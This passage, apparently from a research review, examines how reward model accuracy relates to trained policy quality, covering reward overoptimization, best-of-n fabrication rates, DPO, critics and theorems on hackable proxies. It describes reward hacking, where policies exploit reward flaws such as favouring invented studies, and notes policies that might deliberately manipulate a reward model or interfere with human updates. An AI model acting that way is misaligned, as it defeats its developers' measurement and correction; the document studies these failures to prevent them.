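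In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the quality of the test answers mattered more than which model had written them. The most informative tests compared a very good answer with a middling one for PPO, and a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n. The researchers suggest that PPO changes the policy more aggressively, so the reward model more often ranks answers that are already good. Using more than two answers per prompt also improved the prediction slightly.

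A reward can stay reliable while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on questions with known answers, using the estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. It checked these estimates against the answer key for all 25,600 samples in each run. As the policy changed, the estimates differed from the actual share of correct answers by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. Their error did not grow during training, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, only part of the reward's advantage carried over to the policy, because both rewards gave it almost no usable signal for some groups of answers.

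The most recent direct comparison is in creative writing, where there are no reference answers to check against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes. It agreed with 79% of held-out votes and served as the gold reward. They then trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its verdicts. Some named the better story immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size.

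The researchers used these judges to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy repeatedly writes two new stories, the judge picks one, and a DPO update makes that story more likely. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the less accurate, verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge than the policy trained with the reasoning judge. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the peaks were 961 for the verdict-only judge's policy and 803 for the reasoning judge's policy on an Elo scale, the kind used in chess. The reasoning judge's policy had fallen to 501 by the end of training. In a separate test, some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than later, more accurate versions of the same judges.

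Reward variance doesn't directly explain this result, because online DPO uses only the judge's choice, not the size of the preference. Raychev and colleagues point out that it matters where a judge disagrees with the gold reward, as well as how often. The comparison may also have favoured the winning judges. The gold judge was trained by the same method as they were, to give a verdict without reasoning, so it may share some of their quirks when the stories become unusual. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when they were larger than the policy, so the result gives no reason to prefer weak judges.

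### Which errors matter?

Accuracy counts all ranking mistakes equally, but some do much more damage than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by how they affect the true reward during policy gradient training. The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one, as the reward model in the ibuprofen example did with answer C and its invented study. Training can then lead the policy to write the bad output most of the time.

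Many other errors are benign. If an answer deserves −1 but gets −0.5, and the policy's average score is 0, training will normally make the answer rarer anyway. Errors about outputs that the starting policy almost never writes also have little effect at first. But the proof of this covers only a limited period of training, and the longer the period, the rarer the output has to be, so it is little reassurance about an answer like C if training continues for a long time.

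Beneficial errors are the surprising category. Suppose that 79% of a policy's answers to the ibuprofen question are bad and deserve a reward of −1. Another 20% just say "Ask your doctor", which is safe but not very helpful, and deserve 0.8. The last 1% explain the risk correctly and deserve 1. The policy's average reward is then −0.62. By the rule above, the logit of the mediocre answer rises at a rate of 0.28 and that of the best answer at only 0.016, because the best answer is rare.

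The policy therefore comes to give the mediocre answer almost every time. Nearly all its outputs then have the same score, so the variance is close to zero and training stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in reaching the best answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer is rare enough at the start. A less accurate reward model that wrongly gave "Ask your doctor" a score of −1 would avoid this delay, because the best answer would then be the only one above average.

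By the same reasoning, a bad but common answer can do harm without getting the top score. If its score is merely above average, the policy may keep producing it for a long time during training before shifting to a better one.

The proof covers a single prompt and assumes that learning one answer has no direct effect on the others. In a real language model, learning to say "Ask your doctor" might well make the fuller answer more likely too. Shang and colleagues acknowledge this and show that the delay need not occur when the mediocre and best outputs are similar in a particular way.

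They also found the effect when they trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. One instruction might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave partial credit, with half a point for each instruction followed, while the other gave a point only if the response followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit sometimes taught it only that one, whereas the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit succeeded, so the difference in starting difficulty does not fully determine which reward works better.

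Shang and colleagues used their classification to define a harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a ranking mistake if all the rejected answers score below the policy's current average, since training is unlikely to favour them. They then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually led to a smaller loss of performance. But its correlation with the outcome stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

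This is much weaker than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO with ordinary accuracy, likely because their ten reward models came from the same base model and differed mainly in label noise, while the 13 were chosen for variety. Accuracy seems a good guide when the reward models differ in little else. A developer choosing from a public leaderboard is comparing models that vary in many ways, as the 13 do.

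### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write an explanation before giving a verdict, which can also reveal errors in their reasoning. *R-Align* trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies were within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The proxy reward rose steadily in both cases, but on independent tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

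The judges' explanations suggest why. In one of the paper's examples, someone says that a presentation went terribly, and a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply contains a bulleted list. A policy trained by this judge could learn to write lists instead of sympathetic replies. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

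The researchers then calculated a stricter score, the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons were right. On HelpSteer3, this score correlated at 0.947 with the average performance of the trained policies, while ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.366. The contrast was similar on the other two benchmarks.

These correlations rest on only seven reward models, and the collapse under RRM-32B accounts for much of the contrast. Without that model, the correlation on HelpSteer3, recalculated from the published scores, is 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. Checking the reasons therefore helped mainly by identifying one bad reward model that ordinary accuracy did not reveal, which is still useful for a developer to know in advance. But another AI model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote most of the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them. A reward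 model's written reasons also may not be what determined its verdict.

Training judges on their verdicts alone can make their reasons worse. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40% to 47%. When they rewarded it only if both its verdict and its reasons were right, accuracy rose to 76.3% and that share fell to 29%. In this case, the most accurate judge also trained the best policy. Policies trained with the original judge averaged 59.1 on the independent tests, compared with 59.4 for the judge trained on verdicts alone and 61.7 for the judge trained on both.

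A benchmark can also predict badly because it tests the wrong preferences. Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench to test whether reward models can recognize what a particular user needs, and checked whether its scores predict the quality of personalized answers. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two earlier personalized benchmarks. They conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. But they used only six reward models and one policy with half a billion parameters, and with six reward models even a rank correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance. The narrow error margins they report are for each reward model's accuracy, not for the correlations.

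### Where accuracy still helps

The findings on reward variance concern how fast a policy learns, and those on off-policy tests concern accuracy measured on outputs the policy didn't produce. Neither shows that ranking the policy's own outputs more accurately makes the policy less aligned. Razin and colleagues say that accurate reward models are usually harder to hack. In their experiments, policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

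For best-of-n, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because it always picks the output that the true reward would have picked. The policy doesn't have to learn anything, which helps explain why accuracy usually predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results. Success with best-of-n is therefore limited evidence of how well a reward model will work in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared three types of reward model that did about equally well with best-of-n. With two of them, reward hacking quickly made the policy worse under PPO.

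Correcting errors in the preference data can also improve the trained policy. *CleanRM* (2026) compared ways of correcting for wrong labels in a dataset of safety preferences, then trained two policies with the resulting reward models. Every correction method gave safer policies than the uncorrected labels did. One existing method raised the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter policy from 0.665 to 0.727 on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests.

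The benefit of a more accurate reward model is clearest when the alternative is little better than guessing. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trained AI agents to handle private information appropriately. Language models without special training agreed with human preferences on 43 to 52% of pairs, and using one of them as the reward made the policy worse than it was at the start. Training them as reward models raised agreement by around 30 percentage points. But the strongest reward source was a model without this training that was given human annotations for each prompt when judging.

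## What happens when a policy is pushed harder against the same reward model?

A reward model can rank a policy's outputs very accurately and still lead to terrible answers if developers push the policy hard enough against it. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers about ibuprofen resemble answer C, which cited an invented study, and the reward model scores these fabrications above everything else but ranks all the other answers correctly. If two answers are drawn at random, neither is a fabrication about 96% of the time (0.98² ≈ 0.96), so the reward model correctly ranks about 96% of pairs of the policy's own outputs.

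Best-of-n returns a fabrication whenever at least one of the n draws is a fabrication, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. With the same reward model throughout, this probability rises from 2% for a single draw to 28% at n = 16, 73% at n = 64 and 99% at n = 256.

The effect on quality depends on the other answers. Suppose their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a fabrication has quality 0. The best of n ordinary answers then has an average quality of n/(n + 1), and the answer that best-of-n returns averages 0.98ⁿ × n/(n + 1). The table also shows results for when only 0.5% of answers are fabrications, which raises accuracy to 99%.

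| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Fabrications returned, 96% accuracy | Average quality | Fabrications returned, 99% accuracy | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0.49 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 8% | 0.74 | 2% | 0.78 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 28% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.87 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 73% | 0.27 | 27% | 0.71 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 99% | 0.01 | 72% | 0.28 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 100% | 0.00 | 99% | 0.01 |

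With 96% accuracy, quality peaks at n = 7 and is below its starting level by n = 34. With 99% accuracy, quality is higher at every n and peaks later, at n = 14, but it too eventually falls below its starting level. Making the fabrications four times rarer only lets developers draw about four times as many answers before that happens.

Reinforcement learning can do the same. If ordinary answers score 0 and fabrications score 3, the exact solution to the usual training objective multiplies the fabrications' starting probability by exp(3/β) before rescaling. Fabrications then make up 29% of the trained policy's answers at β = 1 and 89% at β = 0.5.

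### How gold reward rises and falls

Tracing such a curve with human raters would take a huge number of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then used best-of-n or PPO to optimize policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold reward model. The labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold score, so careless labelling cannot explain the proxies' errors.

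The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The coefficient a governs the initial rise, and b governs how strongly the curve bends down. Both vary with the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

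Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.3 for best-of-n. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 1.67, which is 2.8 nats or about 43 draws, with a gain of 0.83. The gain falls to zero at d = a/b = 3.33, which is 11.1 nats or about 180,000 draws. Beyond that point, an answer chosen at random would be better than the one the reward model scores highest. If a better reward model halved b, the highest gain would double and the peak would move to 11.1 nats.

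With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because KL divergences aren't comparable between the two methods. Each PPO step builds on the previous ones, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while for best-of-n it grows roughly with log n. PPO therefore needed a far larger KL divergence both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest average reward that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence, and best-of-n came close to this limit in its experiments. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy reward, though PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

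Better reward models did help. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and under reinforcement learning the coefficient a barely changed, so size mainly helped by weakening the downward bend. More preference data also raised the gold reward, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same penalty on held-out labels withstood optimization equally well, whether size or data accounted for that penalty. This supports the view that better estimation makes a reward model more robust, at least among proxies that learn from the same source.

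The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence and fell short of the proxy reward by almost the same amount. This is limited reassurance about today's models, because Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and warned that their formulas might fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

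A KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. The result is compatible with the finding in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that smaller penalties go with more reward hacking, since a smaller penalty lets the policy move further from where it started.

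Gao and colleagues also estimated, but did not test, how much developers gain by retraining the reward model as the policy changes. If each retraining leaves a and b unchanged and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold reward. Each doubling of the number of rounds then adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimization but brings diminishing gains.

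The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and the results for single questions are much messier. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the answer the proxy scored highest was "A sponge". With 100 draws, it was a description of a tornado, which had a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it was a claim about potholes, which the gold reward model scored slightly higher than the sponge. So the gold reward model also makes mistakes, and a fall in gold reward is only indirect evidence of what people would think. Tests with human raters, covered later, provide some direct evidence.

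### Why random noise cannot make the gold reward fall

It is tempting to think of overoptimization as the result of noise in the scores. Selecting the highest score does favour outputs that got lucky, but Gao and colleagues prove that this alone need not make the gold reward fall. Suppose, as in Wen and colleagues' calculation, that the proxy adds independent noise to the gold score, and that both are normally distributed. If the noise averages zero, then for outputs with a given proxy score,

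expected gold score = average + (proxy score − average) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

where Var stands for variance. The fraction shrinks as the noise grows, but it never becomes negative. Pushing harder therefore brings smaller gains than the proxy suggests, but always brings some.

This makes accuracy a poor guide to how hard a policy can be pushed against a reward model. When the noise varies as much as the gold score, the reward model ranks only 75% of pairs correctly. Yet the answer it scores highest out of 256 is on average about 2 standard deviations better than a typical one, and drawing more answers improves the result further. But with the reward model that was 99% accurate, the highest-scoring answer at n = 256 was a fabrication 72% of the time, because all of that model's errors were at the top of its ranking.

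Since the gold reward did fall in their experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have been of another kind. They mainly blame patterns that hold in the training data but fail outside it. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when they are far too long. Noise that isn't normally distributed can also make the gold reward fall, which matters for the theorems on safe levels of accuracy in the next section.

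### When the curve has another shape

Optimizing harder against an imperfect reward model doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but its ranking is perfect, so best-of-n never makes the outputs worse on average. Errors matter only if they affect the outputs that optimization favours.

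Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four ways the true reward can change as selection becomes stricter in best-of-n and similar methods. It can rise steadily, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The last could happen if moderately high-scoring outputs are bad but the highest-scoring ones are excellent. A developer who stopped at the first sign of decline would then miss the later improvement.

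Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the curve can change direction only once for any bounded true reward, which would make the best n easy to find. The theorem seems too broad. Suppose an output is good if its proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. The chance of returning a good output is 40% with one draw, 60% with three, 1% with a hundred and almost 100% with a million. The curve does change direction at most once if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which may often be roughly true.

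To study errors at the top of the ranking, the researchers built a proxy that matched the true reward except on the highest-scoring outputs, where higher proxy scores meant lower true ones. They tried a softer selection rule, which usually picks a high-scoring output but sometimes picks a lower-scoring one. Even when the proxy was wrong on only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, the best setting of this rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from about 50 draws onwards. But finding that setting requires some true scores, or at least a more trustworthy judge.

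*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measured the share of correct answers to school mathematics problems, a firmer standard than a gold reward model. With ordinary best-of-n, this share rose and then fell as the number of draws increased. It kept rising under a more pessimistic selection rule that penalises unfamiliar outputs. Pushing harder is therefore not always harmful, but here avoiding the harm required changing the selection rule.

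### How much further does more preference data let a policy go?

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model the gold scores of possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy has moved K nats from its starting point and the reward model has learned from M comparisons, the average gain in gold reward is at most

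σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that a given output is a possible answer to the prompt at hand.

The formula combines two limits. First, a policy that has barely moved cannot have improved much. The gain is at most 2σ at 2 nats and 4σ at 8 nats. Second, the data limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and even perfect use of the comparisons cannot do better than picking the best of these. The best of N normal draws is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. This ceiling is 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand relevant outputs and 5.3 for a million, so a thousandfold increase in data raises it by less than half.

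For developers, this means the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. Aouad and colleagues argue that a smaller budget would waste some of the data, while a larger one would risk overoptimization. But their formula only sets a ceiling, so it doesn't predict how far the gold reward falls once a policy exceeds the budget.

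The researchers tested the effect of the amount of data using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M.

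The returns to data clearly diminish, though the exact formula is less certain. The researchers used the gold reward to find each peak, which developers cannot do. They obtained their policies by selecting or reweighting existing outputs, and left policy training and human preferences for future work.

Another reason more data may help slowly is that some errors, such as fabrications, are rare. If 2% of answers are fabrications, about one random pair in 25 contains at least one. At 0.5%, about one pair in 100 does. Ordinary comparisons reveal an error less often as it becomes rarer, even though a strong optimizer may still find it.

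### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO and other direct methods don't train a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this lets them avoid the problem. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which penalize wrongly ordered pairs in different ways. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

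As the models moved further from their starting points, their win rates rose and then fell. With a low β, which allows more movement, win rates often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The models then got worse while still training on new comparisons, so repeated data cannot be the cause. The smallest models declined most, while the largest models trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

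Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow Gao's formula. Win rates still declined after a correction for length, so the models were not just exploiting a preference for long summaries.

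A policy trained with DPO defines an implicit reward, which can be tested for accuracy. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relationship with the policy's win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship. A developer who chose the training run with the most accurate implicit reward would therefore have had little reason to expect the best summaries.

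Their explanation is that preference data leave most of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a starting policy gives answers A and B 45% of the time each and answer C 10% of the time. The data contain two votes, one for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other, so it is the same for the starting policy as for one that gives A and B 1% each and C 98%. No rater has judged C, and nothing in the loss stops the policy from choosing it. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to outputs not in the data.

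GPT-4's judgments may differ from people's, but this evidence is less artificial than a gold-reward experiment in one way, because the training labels came from human raters rather than from GPT-4.

### What does a better value function add?

Better value estimates also make optimization more effective. If the value function, or critic, predicts the proxy reward badly, individual updates become erratic, but in the basic method their average doesn't change.

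The first ibuprofen example shows why. The policy gives A and B equally often, A scores 1 and B scores 0. After each answer, a basic policy gradient method changes A's logit in proportion to the following amounts:

| Predicted value | Change if the policy writes A | Change if the policy writes B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
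| 10 | −4.50 | 5.00 | 0.25 |

Every answer produces the same useful update when the prediction is correct, while a prediction of 10 means training needs many answers before the errors cancel out. But all three predictions push the policy towards A, the wrong answer, because the reward model scores it higher, so a better value function moves the policy towards A more smoothly.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Bringing Value Models Back* that value estimates "don't change the optimized objective in expectation", and add that this makes value modelling resistant to reward hacking. That is true in the sense that a flawed critic doesn't create a new target to exploit, but the policy can still exploit flaws in the reward.

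The averages stay the same only if the critic serves purely as a baseline. PPO often also uses the critic's later predictions in place of part of the final reward. This reduces noise further, but errors in those predictions can push the policy in the wrong direction. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) measures this as a loss of "alignment", meaning how closely an update points towards higher expected reward. Better alignment in this sense is not evidence that the policy better matches what people want.

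In more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, PPO usually did better than GRPO, which has no critic, when each update used few samples. GRPO mostly caught up when each update used many. In one set of runs, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to carry out tasks by typing computer commands. PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, but with 2,048 the methods were within 0.6 points. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computing time. These command-line results come from one training run per setting, but they suggest that a critic mostly reduces the number of samples needed.

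Ordinary critics for language models often make poor predictions. *VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's critic barely beat chance at ranking possible reasoning steps, and *Hista and Numca* (2026) found that its predictions fell back to roughly the average reward for the prompt. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which the critic's prediction stays fairly flat even though the chance of success changes sharply partway through an answer.

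Better critics can improve the trained policy. Shan and colleagues found that the errors of ordinary critics hardly shrank as the models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained a critic to reason in writing before predicting whether a partly finished mathematics solution would succeed. It picked the better of two possible next steps 71% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary critic. The policy trained with it answered 51.9% of test questions correctly, compared with 50.4% with an ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO, although each training step took about twice as much computation as in standard PPO. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), a critic that could see other checked answers to the same question also made better predictions and led to better policies, with no change to the reward.

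Shan and colleagues also found that GPT-5 was a worse critic than their much smaller trained model, even though GPT-5 was far better at mathematics. The critic has to predict whether this particular policy will finish the solution correctly, which depends on the policy's tendencies and weaknesses. A good critic therefore needs information about the policy and its reward, not about what users want.

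The reward in these mathematics experiments was for correct answers, so higher reward was real progress. The experiments don't test what a better critic does when the reward model is flawed. Gao's results suggest that a better critic could bring the policy to the peak in gold reward sooner, and past it sooner if training continues.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) suggests that overoptimization can also harm the critic, because extremely high rewards may not reflect answer quality and can make the critic's learning unstable. It proposes converting each score into the probability, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that the answer would beat a reference answer. If A is the reference, A receives 0.5 and C receives 0.88, instead of their original scores of 1 and 3. An answer that scored 10 would receive almost exactly 1. The policy then gains much less from extreme scores,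 but C still receives more than A.

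## How accurate must a reward model be before it is safe to optimize?

Developers would like to know how small a reward model's error must be for a policy to maximize the model's score without serious loss. Such a threshold exists if the error is small on every possible output, but most of the guarantee is lost if the error is small only on average.

### A small error on every output

Suppose the proxy reward is never more than e away from the true reward, whatever the output. Let P be the policy with the highest average proxy reward, and T the policy with the highest average true reward. Then

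true(P) ≥ proxy(P) − e ≥ proxy(T) − e ≥ true(T) − 2e

The first and last steps hold because the two rewards differ by at most e, and the middle step holds because P maximizes the proxy. P's true reward is therefore at most 2e below the optimum. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and e is 0.01, even perfect optimization of the proxy loses at most 0.02 of true reward.

This guarantee is hard to use because e has to cover the worst error on any answer. A single fabricated answer that deserves 0 but scores 1 makes e equal to 1 and the guarantee useless, and nobody can check every answer a language model might write. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, add that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some situations.

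The guarantee can also cover only the policies being compared. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an agent that decides whether to learn from new experience by estimating how well it would do if it did and if it didn't. If both estimates are within e of the truth, the agent rejects any change that would make it worse by more than 2e. But the estimate for the changed policy is more likely to be wrong, because that policy may do things the evaluator has never seen.

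### A small error on average

Developers can estimate a reward model's average error from a sample of the starting policy's outputs, but best-of-n sampling can increase that error. An output can be selected only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance of drawing it once. Best-of-n can therefore multiply any output's probability, and hence the average error, by up to n. On a 0-to-1 scale, an average error of 0.01 under the starting policy allows an average gap of up to 0.64 between the proxy reward and the true reward at n = 64.

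This simple bound is somewhat too pessimistic. In the worst case, 1% of answers should score 0 but the reward model scores them 1, above all the others, which it scores perfectly. Best-of-64 then returns a bad answer with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%, so the gap is 0.47, still 47 times the error the developer measured.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that a high win rate does not protect against a loss of true reward either. By the proxy's own scores, the best of 64 sampled answers beats a new one 64 times in 65, but the loss of true reward can grow roughly with the square root of the number of answers sampled.

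A cleverer way of selecting answers helps only up to a point. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a limit that applies to every selection method. It depends on the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's answers, and on coverage, which measures how often that policy already gives the answers one is hoping for. If the target is an answer that the policy gives 1% of the time, the coverage number is 1/0.01 = 100. For any method, there is some case in which it falls short of the target by at least

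¼ × √(coverage number) × error

With an error of 0.1, this is 0.25. The accuracy that developers need thus depends on how rare good answers are to begin with.

### Rewards that leave something out

A proxy can be exactly right about everything it measures and still omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose proxy depends on only some of the attributes people care about. Limited resources force the robot to trade the attributes off against each other.

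Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises until all four equal 5, which gives the maximum of 20. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two fall to 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

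Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility in such a model can eventually fall below any given level. The theorem has two main conditions. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. In the example above, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.

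A learned reward model has no explicit list of attributes, but its data can still omit some. For example, raters who compare two answers cannot see how a million such answers would affect a community. More comparisons of the same kind would improve the model's accuracy without adding information about those effects.

The theorem assumes a fixed proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the result changes if people can update it. In the example, it is right to increase revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and stopping the system there would give the best outcome. Updating the proxy works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their updates. Another remedy is to make the robot hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to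 do for attributes nobody has listed.

### When is a proxy unhackable?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets the strictest standard, which is that a proxy must never rank two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. A proxy that does so is called hackable. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If each policy is a fixed choice of which rooms to clean, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen can create ties but can't reverse an order. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic, with a true reward of 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, with a true reward of 2.

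Even the first proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. One that cleans the attic one day in ten, chosen at random, and otherwise does nothing averages 0.1 on both, so the proxy wrongly ranks it higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If neither reward is constant, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies that may act at random only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds for only those policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that are almost free of randomness.

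When the policies are limited to a finite list, there is nearly always a useful proxy that differs from the true reward but is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found one exception missing from the original proof, which occurs when the policies' behaviour varies along only a single line.

Language models sample their words at random, so by this standard no realistic reward model is accurate enough. But the standard doesn't account for how much true reward is lost. A proxy that is within 0.01 of the true reward on every output can be hackable, even though maximizing it gives a true reward at most 0.02 below the maximum. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The definition also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. *Repairing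 Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only the proxy's optimal policy with a reference policy, a narrower test that is closer to what a developer needs to know.

### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the usual KL penalty can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

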